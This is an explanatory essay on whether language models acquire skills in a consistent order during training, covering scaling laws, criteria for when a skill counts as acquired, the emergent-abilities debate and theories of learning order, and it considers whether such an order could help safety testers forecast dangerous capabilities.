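# Do language models acquire skills in a stable order, and can that order forecast dangerous capabilities?

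## The question and the argument from order to forecast

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It gains its abilities during training, when an automatic procedure adjusts it to fit a very large body of writing, rather than from developers programming each one. Early in training, a model does little more than repeat common words. Later it can form plurals, add numbers, answer questions about a passage and repair code. Researchers have begun to ask whether every model gains these abilities in the same order. If so, they might be able to use that order to predict what a new model will be able to do next, including things that people could use to cause severe harm.

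A skill is a narrow ability that a defined task can test, such as forming a plural. A capability, such as breaking into a computer network, is broader and usually requires many skills. Dangerous capabilities are those that could enable severe harm, especially through cyberattacks, biological weapons or the automation of AI research.

### How models train and how researchers measure them

Training begins with pretraining. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,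 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives the length of pretraining as weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The amount of calculation, called compute, grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations.

Developers then post-train the model by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the correct answer to a sum. This stage usually takes less compute than pretraining, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it can substantially shift performance on tasks while pretraining compute stays the same. Throughout training, developers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints. Anyone who has the checkpoints can later test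 what the model could do when each one was saved.

Researchers usually measure progress in pretraining by loss. The loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. Researchers average this over text that the model has not seen. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are closer to what people care about, but most mix skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that may require fluency with numbers, planning over several steps and an understanding of the wording. A stalled score does not show which of these the model lacks.

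### What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. The usual formula, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, is

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is a floor that no amount of scale removes. Researchers estimate the constants from small models and then calculate the loss of a large one before training it. This is a scaling law. Bengio and colleagues report that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, though they add that it is an observed regularity and may break down beyond the range of past experience.

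A forecast of loss doesn't show which skills a model will acquire, because loss is an average over all the text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, and a model goes from guessing among ten digits (a loss of 2.30) to certainty. The model has acquired arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 0.000023, which nobody would notice on a loss curve. Liu and colleagues point out that loss can decline smoothly while quite different skills appear in sudden transitions.

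Researchers have therefore tried to add a second step, from loss to performance on particular tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that 18 of them (39%) showed a smooth relation that one could extend to larger models. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. The set-up also mattered. A test of commonsense questions gave a clean trend in one study but a curve that changed direction in another, which offered fewer answer choices. All 46 tasks come from a single project, so 39% is not a general rate, but it is low enough that forecasters should not assume a smooth trend without checking. Sudden jumps are the worst case for a forecaster because, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, performance looks the same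 at all the smaller scales, which leaves no slope to extend.

More hopefully, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of pretraining data have a similar spread of capabilities when they reach the same loss, whether they got there through more parameters, more data or a different architecture. The link between loss and any one capability can still be irregular. But if that link is the same for all models trained on the same mix, they should acquire skills in the same order. A different mix changes the link, and may change the order too.

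A stable order could forecast a skill while every model still scores at chance on it, which scaling laws cannot do. If models reliably acquire twenty skills before the twenty-first, their progress through the twenty shows how close they are to the twenty-first.

### Five premises

The argument that leads from an order of skills to a forecast of dangerous capabilities needs all of the following to be true.

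1. Acquiring a skill is a definable event: a stated criterion picks out the checkpoint at which a model has gained it.
2. Skills come in the same order across training runs, model sizes and model families (groups of models that share a developer and a design).
3. The order fits a scale, on which every skill has a difficulty and every model has an ability, both expressed as numbers.
4. The scale still holds for models that nobody has built yet.
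5. Dangerous capabilities lie on this scale along with ordinary skills.

An invented example shows what each premise contributes. Two models, Ash and Birch, have finished training, and a third, Cedar, is still in training after 150 billion tokens. Testers track four skills. A skill's acquisition point, which many papers call the point of emergence, is the first checkpoint where the model answers at least half of the test questions correctly. The table gives the acquisition points in billions of training tokens.

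| Skill | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a plural | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Adding two three-digit numbers | 80 | 160 | 120 |
| Repairing a short program | 160 | 320 | not yet |
| Finding a security flaw in a short program | 640 | 1,280 | not yet |

Skills can be put in order only if acquiring each one is a definable event. Suppose that Ash reaches a pass mark of 50% on repairing programs before it does so on finding security flaws, but reaches 80% on finding security flaws first. The order would then depend on which pass mark the testers chose. Scores can also rise, fall and rise again, which gives one skill several possible acquisition points.

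If models share an order, we can predict from the table that Cedar will learn to repair programs before it learns to find security flaws. In 2026, Liu and colleagues reported such an order across nine real models. Agreement between Ash and Birch alone would be weak evidence, because four skills can be ordered in 24 ways and two unrelated orders would match by chance one time in 24. If models don't share an order, Cedar may learn to find security flaws first, and testers who wait for program repair before starting security tests would start too late.

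The order doesn't show how far apart the skills are, so the forecaster also needs a scale. In both finished models, addition took four times as many tokens as plurals, program repair took twice as many as addition, and finding flaws took four times as many as program repair. If one point on the scale stands for one doubling of tokens and plurals have difficulty 1, then addition has difficulty 3, program repair 4 and flaw-finding 6. Cedar's ability is now about 3.3, which is 0.7 points short of program repair and 2.7 short of flaw-finding. (With real test answers, researchers can estimate such numbers using item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing.) If Birch had instead needed 5,000 billion tokens to find flaws, the order would be the same, but the gap between program repair and flaw-finding would differ between the two finished models, so Cedar's distance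 from flaw-finding would be unknown.

A scale of this kind need not match human ideas of difficulty. Bengio and colleagues describe the capabilities of current systems as "jagged", because the systems excel at some hard tasks and fail at some that seem simple. This is a problem for ranking tasks by how hard people find them, but it weakens the argument only if different models are jagged in different ways.

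Everything so far describes existing checkpoints. To predict that Cedar will repair programs at 240 billion tokens and find security flaws at 960 billion, a forecaster must assume that each doubling will keep adding one point and that the difficulties will stay the same. If Cedar's developer switches to training data that is mostly code, Cedar might find flaws at 400 billion tokens instead. Post-training could also change when the skill appears. Forecasting is easier in this example than in practice because Ash and Birch can already find flaws, so the skill has a known place on the scale. At the frontier, the skill that matters most may be one that no finished model has, and the forecaster must estimate its difficulty too.

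The last premise covers the step from finding a flaw in a short program to breaking into a company's network, which also takes tools, planning and recovery from mistakes. Even if Cedar progressed exactly as forecast, its progress could be a poor guide to whether it can break into a network. A dangerous capability can also be missing from a model with high general ability. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, and such a model could still be highly capable in general. A scale of ability also doesn't measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

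### What next, when and how strong

"Predicting capabilities" can mean any of three forecasts. The most modest is a forecast of which skill a model will acquire next, which for Cedar is program repair. This forecast requires only a workable definition of acquisition and an order that models share.

Forecasting when a skill will appear also requires knowing how much more effective compute it needs and how fast effective compute will grow. That growth depends on how fast developers add compute and how fast they learn to use it better. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that efficiency improves between twofold and sixfold a year. Together, these rates mean that effective compute would grow 10- to 30-fold a year. Even if a forecaster knew exactly that a capability needed 100 times the effective compute of today's models,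 it could be 16 to 24 months away.

How strong the capability will be is a separate question. With the S-shaped curve that item response theory commonly uses, Cedar would find about 27% of the security flaws at 480 billion tokens, 50% at 960 billion and 73% at 1,920 billion. The 50% mark defines acquisition but has no special meaning for safety. At 480 billion tokens, half the amount needed for acquisition, an attacker who can try three times, with an independent 27% chance each time, would already succeed in 61% of cases.

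### Why safety testers want a forecast

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulations and company commitments already tie the release of a model to an assessment of its risks. It adds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after release. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that discovers this at the end of training has little time to prepare.

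The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* goes further and asks developers for forecasts. It is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. They also run lighter tests during development at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. A reliable order of skills would help them choose which tests to run at the next trigger point. Relying on an order that doesn't hold could do harm, because a developer might skip the tests for hacking if easier skills had not yet appeared.

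Experts disagree about how far such forecasts are possible. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. Researchers cannot yet determine whether new prediction methods will change this, and they disagree about how unpredictable this emergence is. The report gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. That improvement came from a change in the prompt, so part of the dispute is about how to test for a skill, not when training produces it. But extrapolating task performance remains difficult even with carefully constructed metrics, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. The safety report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the study by Liu and colleagues. In July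 2026, the Singapore Consensus still listed predicting progress in AI capabilities as a research task.

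## What counts as acquiring a skill

Forecasting dangerous capabilities from the order in which models acquire skills assumes that acquiring a skill is a definable event. Testers cannot observe a skill directly, so they infer it from the model's score on a task, which is a set of questions with an answer format and a marking rule.

GSM8K consists of word problems like this one: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" To solve it, a model must understand that every tray holds 12 rolls, plan a multiplication followed by a subtraction, and calculate 72 and then 22. Testers could test each of these skills separately, for instance by asking only for 6 × 12. The capability that people care about, solving practical problems with numbers, is broader than the benchmark. Because a model needs all three skills to score well on GSM8K, the checkpoint at which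 it reaches 50% mostly reflects when it acquired the last of them.

Even a narrow task requires the model to answer in the right format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last layers of a small trained model and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they had not learned to give a valid choice. A rise from 0% to 25% on this test therefore shows that a model has learned the format, but not whether it knows the subjects.

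### Criteria for acquisition

The simplest criterion is an absolute threshold, a pass mark that is the same for every model. If a(t) is the model's accuracy at checkpoint t, the acquisition point is the first t at which a(t) reaches a fixed value such as 80%. With a relative threshold, the acquisition point is the first t at which a(t) reaches, say, 80% of the model's highest accuracy on the task at any checkpoint. The table gives an invented model's accuracy, in percent, on three tasks to show how much the choice of threshold can matter.

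| Billions of training tokens | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a plural | 20 | 40 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 0 | 0 | 5 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Naming a country's currency | 15 | 30 | 40 | 42 | 44 | 45 |

With an absolute threshold of 50%, the model acquires plurals first, at 60 billion tokens, then addition at 80 billion, and it never acquires currencies. With an absolute threshold of 80%, addition comes first and plurals follow at 120 billion. With a relative threshold of 80% of the model's best score on each skill, currencies come first. The model's best score on currencies is 45%, so the threshold is 36%, which it passes at 60 billion tokens. Addition follows at 80 billion and plurals at 100 billion.

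Plurals and addition swap order between the two absolute thresholds because the addition curve is much steeper (in item response theory, it has higher discrimination). The model goes from 5% to 90% on addition between two checkpoints, so the acquisition point is the same under all three criteria. The choice of criterion matters most for skills that improve slowly.

A relative threshold shows when a model did most of its learning on a task, but it can count a skill as acquired when the model still gets most questions wrong, as with currencies here. Liu and colleagues suggest this is one reason their nine models agreed much less under relative thresholds than under absolute ones. Forecasters also can't apply a relative threshold during a training run, because they don't yet know the model's best score.

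In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a single prompt, such as the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and checked whether the correct next token (here "9") had a higher probability than every other token. This criterion sets no minimum probability, so a model can acquire a skill while giving the correct token a probability of only 30%, provided that every other token has a lower one. To find the change among the 154 checkpoints in each run, they tested a middle checkpoint, discarded the half of the run that could not contain the change, and repeated the process, which takes about eight tests. They then set the acquisition point midway between the last checkpoint that failed and the first that passed. This search works only if a model that starts to answer correctly continues to do so, and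 they confirmed that this held in their runs.

### Lucky scores

Many learning curves are noisy, and one lucky score can produce a false acquisition point. Three of the logic tasks that Liu and colleagues used have just 12 true-or-false questions each. A model that guesses can produce 2^12 = 4,096 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. To reach 80% it needs at least 10 right answers, and 66 + 12 + 1 = 79 of the patterns have 10, 11 or 12. Its chance of passing at any one checkpoint is therefore 79/4,096, or about 1.9%. If testers try 20 checkpoints and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false crossing is

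1 − (1 − 79/4,096)^20 ≈ 0.32

or about 32%. With a threshold of 50% the test would be almost useless, because a guessing model gets more than half the answers right 39% of the time at each checkpoint.

Neighbouring checkpoints tend to give similar answers, so 32% is probably too high for a real run. Still, errors of this kind make short tasks with few answer options appear too early in the order.

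One remedy is to require the model to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints in a row. Liu and colleagues required 80% accuracy at three. For the guessing model, again assuming independence, this lowers the chance of a false acquisition from 32% to about 0.01%. The rule gives less protection if neighbouring checkpoints repeat the same lucky guesses. It can also delay the recorded date of a real acquisition. A model that answers 85% of such questions correctly will get 10 or more out of 12 only 74% of the time, and three times in a row only 40% of the time. Longer tests avoid this trade-off, since a guessing model scores 80 or more out of 100 less than once in a billion attempts.

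### Comparing two orders

Once testers have acquisition points for two models, they can rank the skills in each and calculate how well the rankings agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of skills and d is the difference between a skill's two ranks. Suppose one model acquires five skills in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four skills move by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average. With only five skills, 0.8 is weak evidence of a shared order, because two unrelated orders agree at least that well one time in 15.

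Forecasts can also be wrong even when the correlation is high. After the second model acquires skills 1, 2 and 3, someone who knew only the first model's order would predict skill 4 next, but the second model acquires skill 5.

Ties complicate the calculation. If a model acquires two skills between the same pair of checkpoints, testers can't tell which came first, so they usually give both the average of the ranks they occupy. Liu and colleagues tested 91 tasks at about 20 checkpoints per model, so many of their tasks had to share an acquisition point. Wide gaps between checkpoints can also make separate events look like one. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a model that fills in missing words seemed to improve its use of short and long stretches of context at the same time, possibly because fewer checkpoints were saved at that stage of training.

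Skills that a model never acquires create a larger tie. Liu and colleagues put them all in last place. This is sensible, since a skill the model still lacks at the end comes later than any it has, but it can raise the correlation a good deal. Suppose two models acquire the same five of ten skills and none of the others. Even if the correlation between their orders for those five is zero, the correlation across all ten is 0.86. The same skills are hard for both models, but knowing that would not help anyone predict which of the first five comes next.

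### The dispute over sudden abilities

Much of the research on acquisition grew out of an argument about whether abilities appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They compared finished models of different sizes, whereas an acquisition point is a moment within a single training run. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. In Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the trend from smaller models.

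They also gave several reasons for caution. Marking only exact answers as correct can hide gradual progress, and on six tasks, loss improved among small models even though their scores did not. The scale needed for an ability also varied between models. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance while much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

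*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) generalizes the point about exact answers to explain why steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden gain on the whole answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts accuracy from 3% to 17%, and raising p by another 0.2, to 0.9, lifts accuracy to 59%.

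Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by rescoring the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, and found smooth improvement instead of jumps. They also wrote more test questions, and found that even the small models were above chance on exact answers, but by too little for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact answers and multiple choice. They claimed only that some reported cases of sudden gains came from the way researchers measured them, not that models never gain abilities suddenly.

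Partial credit can make a badly wrong answer look nearly right. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. The three correct digits are of little use to someone who needs the sum.

There is also evidence that continuous measures can change abruptly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters throughout training. On MMLU, all three scored near 25% until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores rose. The probability they gave to the correct option followed the same pattern, staying flat and then climbing gradually. This counts against the idea that continuous measures always improve steadily. Baherwani and colleagues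 found a sharper change in single runs of models with up to 410 million parameters, where the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

Zhao and colleagues offered a third explanation, in which chance plays a large part. They trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, varying the model's size and the random seed. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned the task and those that had not. The share that succeeded rose fairly steadily with size, apart from an abrupt start at the smallest size that could learn the task. A researcher who trains one model at each size could see either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss instead of marking answers right or wrong.

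Other evidence favours gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that examined thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. This is compatible with sudden learning on a smaller scale. If a model learns to answer each of 100 questions suddenly but at a different time, its score on the whole set will rise smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) separates the average loss into losses on individual examples and finds many breakthroughs that are not visible in the average.

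Berti and colleagues survey the dispute and conclude that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. Wei and colleagues were right that some changes are abrupt, though a jump in a score is not enough to show an abrupt change, as Schaeffer and colleagues correctly argued.

Researchers can rank skills without deciding how suddenly each one appears, because the ranking depends only on when each skill crosses the threshold. Liu and colleagues chose simple thresholds for this reason. But the marking rule can still affect the order when answers differ in length. Suppose a model is always equally likely to get a token right on two tasks, one with one-token answers and one with five-token answers. Under exact marking, which requires every token to be right, it reaches 80% accuracy on the first task when that probability is 0.80, and on the second only when it is about 0.96. Exact marking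 would put the short-answer task earlier in every such model, so some of the agreement between models could come from the answer lengths in the tasks they share.

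## Why there might be an order at all

Shared test formats can make models look more alike than they are. But if models really do gain skills in the same order, something in training must cause it. A forecaster needs to know the cause because it determines which changes would change the order. An order could arise because skills differ in how often they are needed to predict the training text, how simple they are for a network to represent, or whether they build on other skills.

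### Frequency

A model lowers its loss most by learning what it needs most often. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory of scaling laws on this idea. The theory assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, or quanta, each of which is a fact, procedure or basic skill that the model either has or lacks. An ideally trained model learns them in order from most to least used.

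They also assume that use falls off as a power law. The skill of rank k helps to predict a randomly chosen token with probability

p_k = k^−(a+1) / ζ(a+1)

where a is a positive constant and ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^−(a+1) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To get from here to a scaling law, suppose that each prediction relies on exactly one skill. The loss on it is u if the model lacks the skill, and a smaller number v if the model has it. A model with the first n skills then has the average loss

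L_n = v + (u − v)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

The sum in the second pair of brackets is the share of the text that calls for skills the model still lacks. For large n, it is close to the integral of k^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−a / a, divided by ζ(a+1). So

L_n − v ≈ (u − v) n^−a / (a ζ(a+1))

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size N, and the loss above the floor v falls as N^−a. This relationship has the same form as the size term in the usual scaling law. With a = 0.5, a model needs four times as many skills, and so four times as many parameters, to halve its loss above the floor. The average loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill all at once.

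In this theory, changing the data mixture can reorder skills. With a = 0.5, a model uses the skill of rank 100 one-thousandth as often as the top skill, since 100^−1.5 = 0.001. If a developer adds text that makes this skill ten times as common, its frequency rises to one-hundredth of the top skill's. Since k^−1.5 = 0.01 at k ≈ 21.5, the skill moves up to about rank 22. In general, making a skill m times as common divides its rank by about m^(1/(a+1)).

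This change would barely affect a rank correlation. The skill the developer boosted has jumped 78 places, but the correlation between the old and new orders is still 0.96 across the first 100 skills.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial data set of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. To solve each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones, a property called parity. Small networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss followed a power law. The results were noisier when the researchers varied the size of the network, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which puzzles each network learned.

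The evidence from real language is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open language models, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.083, so the theory implies that the use of skills falls with rank k as k^−1.083. At that exponent, making the skill of rank 100 ten times as common would move it to about rank 12. To test the predicted exponent, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by their gradients. A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, so tokens with similar gradients probably rely on similar parts of the model. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The result fits the theory, but it would also fit many others.

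Most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of one. Either several skills help predict each token, or learning doesn't come in discrete pieces. Michaud and colleagues assume that it does, and describe this as probably their riskiest assumption. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law from a statistical model of the data instead of assuming it, but suggests that networks learn the pieces gradually and in parallel.

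Even if frequency determines the order in which skills are learned, it may not determine the time between them. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, as the quantization model supposes, the skill of rank 100 takes 1,000 times as long as the first when a = 0.5. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Physics of Skill Learning* that this relationship depends on the optimiser, the rule that uses gradients to update parameters. They simulated two unrelated skills, one rarer than the other. With plain gradient descent, the rarer skill took longer in proportion to its rarity. With a rule that uses only the sign of each number in the gradient, it took about twice as long as the common skill, however rare it was. The common skill determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it, so the rarer skill makes progress only afterwards. Adam, a popular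 optimiser, gave results in between.

In the extreme version of this account, skills follow one another at equal intervals, so the skill of rank 100 takes 100 times as long to learn as the first, rather than 1,000 times. The order that testers measure under one optimiser might therefore hold under another, but the time between skills, which they need to predict dates, might not. Some optimisers could also change the order. In the same simulations, training with an optimiser called Lion produced some rare skills but left some common ones unlearned.

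Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. This would be valuable because it doesn't require a model that already has the capability. But *Physics of Skill Learning* points out that nobody knows how to divide language modelling into skills, let alone count how often each one occurs.

### Simplicity

Two equally common patterns can differ in how readily a network learns them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the right label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling the complex features left classification perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to about chance. Frequency can't explain this, because every feature was equally informative. A network may therefore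 never learn a complex pattern if a simple one predicts the label equally well. Removing the simple pattern from the data could change what the network learns, as well as when it learns it.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the mathematics for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. They broke the relation between inputs and outputs in the training data into independent patterns. Each has a strength s, which measures how strongly it links inputs to outputs across the whole data set. If w is the amount of a pattern that the network has learned so far, then with small, balanced starting weights

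τ dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Learning is slow when w is near zero, fast in the middle, and slow again as w approaches s. The time to go from w₀ to w₁ is

t = (τ/2s) ln[w₁(s − w₀) / (w₀(s − w₁))]

This time is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the pattern, because the logarithm changes little. Take two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at 0.001. The network learns half of the strong one by time 1.04τ and half of the weak one by 3.45τ. At time 2τ, it has learned nearly all of the strong pattern and about 5% of the weak one, so the two appear as separate stages. In data organised like a family tree, the network learns broad distinctions first, such as between plants and animals, and finer ones later.

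A pattern's strength comes from the data, and adding examples of a weak pattern makes it stronger. This kind of simplicity therefore overlaps with frequency, and a new data mixture could change the order here too. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a nonlinear network on the same task, but warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer a newer account in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a solution simple if the network could express it with few units. A unit may be a neuron or an attention head, a component that lets a language model draw information from other tokens.

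One explanation starts from the fact that a large network can imitate a small one by leaving its extra units at zero or making them copies of others. If training would stop at some solution in the small network, it can also stop there in the large one. In the large network, though, this point is usually a saddle, where the loss is flat but some direction still leads downhill. A network that starts with small weights first approaches the best solution available to a single unit and stays nearby for a while, with the loss hardly changing. Small differences in the weights then grow until another unit comes into use, the loss drops, and the network approaches a two-unit solution.

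These resting points follow from the architecture, so they exist for any training data. What the network learns at each stage, and when, depends on more than the architecture. In linear networks, the timing comes from the different strengths of the patterns in the data. In a simplified attention layer, it also depends on the random starting weights, because large units grow disproportionately fast. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². A unit that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 at time 49, when one that started at 0.01 has only reached about 0.02.

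In a test where all the patterns were equally strong, the linear networks learned everything in one step after an initial plateau, while the simplified attention layer still learned in stages, though with shorter plateaus. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus too, whereas widening the linear networks had little effect. Larger random starting weights made the stages less distinct in both types of model.

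The order also depends on the design of the attention layer, and a modest change to that design can remove it altogether. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates a related result for a simplified attention layer. The layer learns one direction in the data at a time, strongest first, if it keeps two of its weight tables separate, but it learns all the directions at once if the designer merges them.

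It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics of two-layer networks and offer only simulations and conjectures for deeper ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that researchers have not fully established how this process relates to how attention heads specialise in realistic language models.

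A task can also be difficult even when its function is simple. A child can check whether 20 coins show an even number of heads by counting, but the time networks need to learn such parity puzzles grows exponentially with the number of items. Naming a country's currency takes a single step, but the task covers nearly 200 separate facts, each appearing in the training text with its own frequency. Liu and colleagues argue that measures of a function's simplicity cannot quantify a task's complexity. The theory explains why networks might learn in stages, but nobody can yet use it to predict the order in which they will learn a given list of tasks.

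### Dependence

A skill may also come late because it uses others. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, researchers trained a small network on three equally common parity puzzles at once. Two used separate pairs of digits, and the third used all four of those digits. The network began to learn the third only after it had mastered the first two. Four-digit puzzles are harder in general, which could have explained the delay, so the researchers replaced the third puzzle with one on four unrelated digits. The network took much longer to learn that one, which suggests that it had used what it learned from the first two puzzles to learn the original third.

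A common skill could arrive late if it depends on rarer ones. When the same researchers made each skill in their equations depend on the one before it, the simulated skills arrived in that order, even though the first was the rarest and the last the most common. This result follows from the equations and is not evidence about real models.

In *Skill-it!* (2023), Chen, Roberts and colleagues looked for dependence between skills in language models. They drew skills as points in a graph, with an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model needed no more data in total to learn B from an equal mixture of A and B than from B alone. This test is demanding because half the mixture is examples of A, which must help the model learn B at least as much as the examples of B they replace.

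In one experiment, a model with 125 million parameters was given chains of statements, such as "r is 1, y is the opposite of r, b is the opposite of y", and had to give the value of the third variable. It reached the target loss in 35.9% fewer steps when it trained on equal numbers of questions about the first, second and third variables than when it trained only on questions about the third. Since only a third of the mixture was about the third variable, the model needed about a fifth as many of those questions.

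The gains were smaller for skills in ordinary language. To teach a model to write questions in Spanish, the researchers trained it on writing and answering questions in both Spanish and English. Only a quarter of the data was for writing Spanish questions, but the loss on that task was 4.1% lower than after the same amount of training on Spanish question-writing alone.

An arrow shows that one skill helps with another, but not that the first must come before the second. In three-digit addition, the model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit. A person would expect the ones digit to help with the tens instead, because the ones digit determines whether to carry and can be worked out without the tens. Arrows can in principle run in both directions between two skills, in which case they imply no order.

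The graph also depends on how researchers divide the data into skills. It had 97.4% of the possible arrows when the skills were instruction types in one data set, but only 3.9% when they were document sources in a collection of legal texts. Neither graph gives a useful order, because almost every skill helps every other in the first and almost none do in the second. A graph of task categories in a third data set had 42.7%, and Chen and colleagues used graphs like this one to choose training data. If they are right, a developer can get a model to learn a skill sooner by adding data for the skills that help with it, even without more examples of the skill itself.

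### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask how models learn to combine skills. They assume that understanding any piece of text takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a large set. They define a model's competence on a skill, or on a pair of skills, as its success rate on questions about texts that need that skill or both skills in the pair. They take the scaling law as given and work out what a lower loss implies for competence.

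The argument works by joining texts. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 10% of texts. If we join the texts in random pairs, at most 20% of the joined texts contain a mistake. Suppose we then scale up the model and its data tenfold, which roughly halves the excess loss, and the mistakes fall to 5%. At most 10% of the joined texts now contain a mistake, the same as the smaller model's rate on single texts. A joined text also requires twice as many skills, so we can group its skills into pairs and apply the earlier guarantee to those pairs.

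After a tenfold scale-up, the theory guarantees the same competence on most pairs of skills as it did on most single skills. A second tenfold increase extends this guarantee to groups of four, and a third extends it to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10^32 ways to pick eight in sequence, far more than the 10^13 tokens in a large training set, so the model must be competent at combinations that never appeared in its training data.

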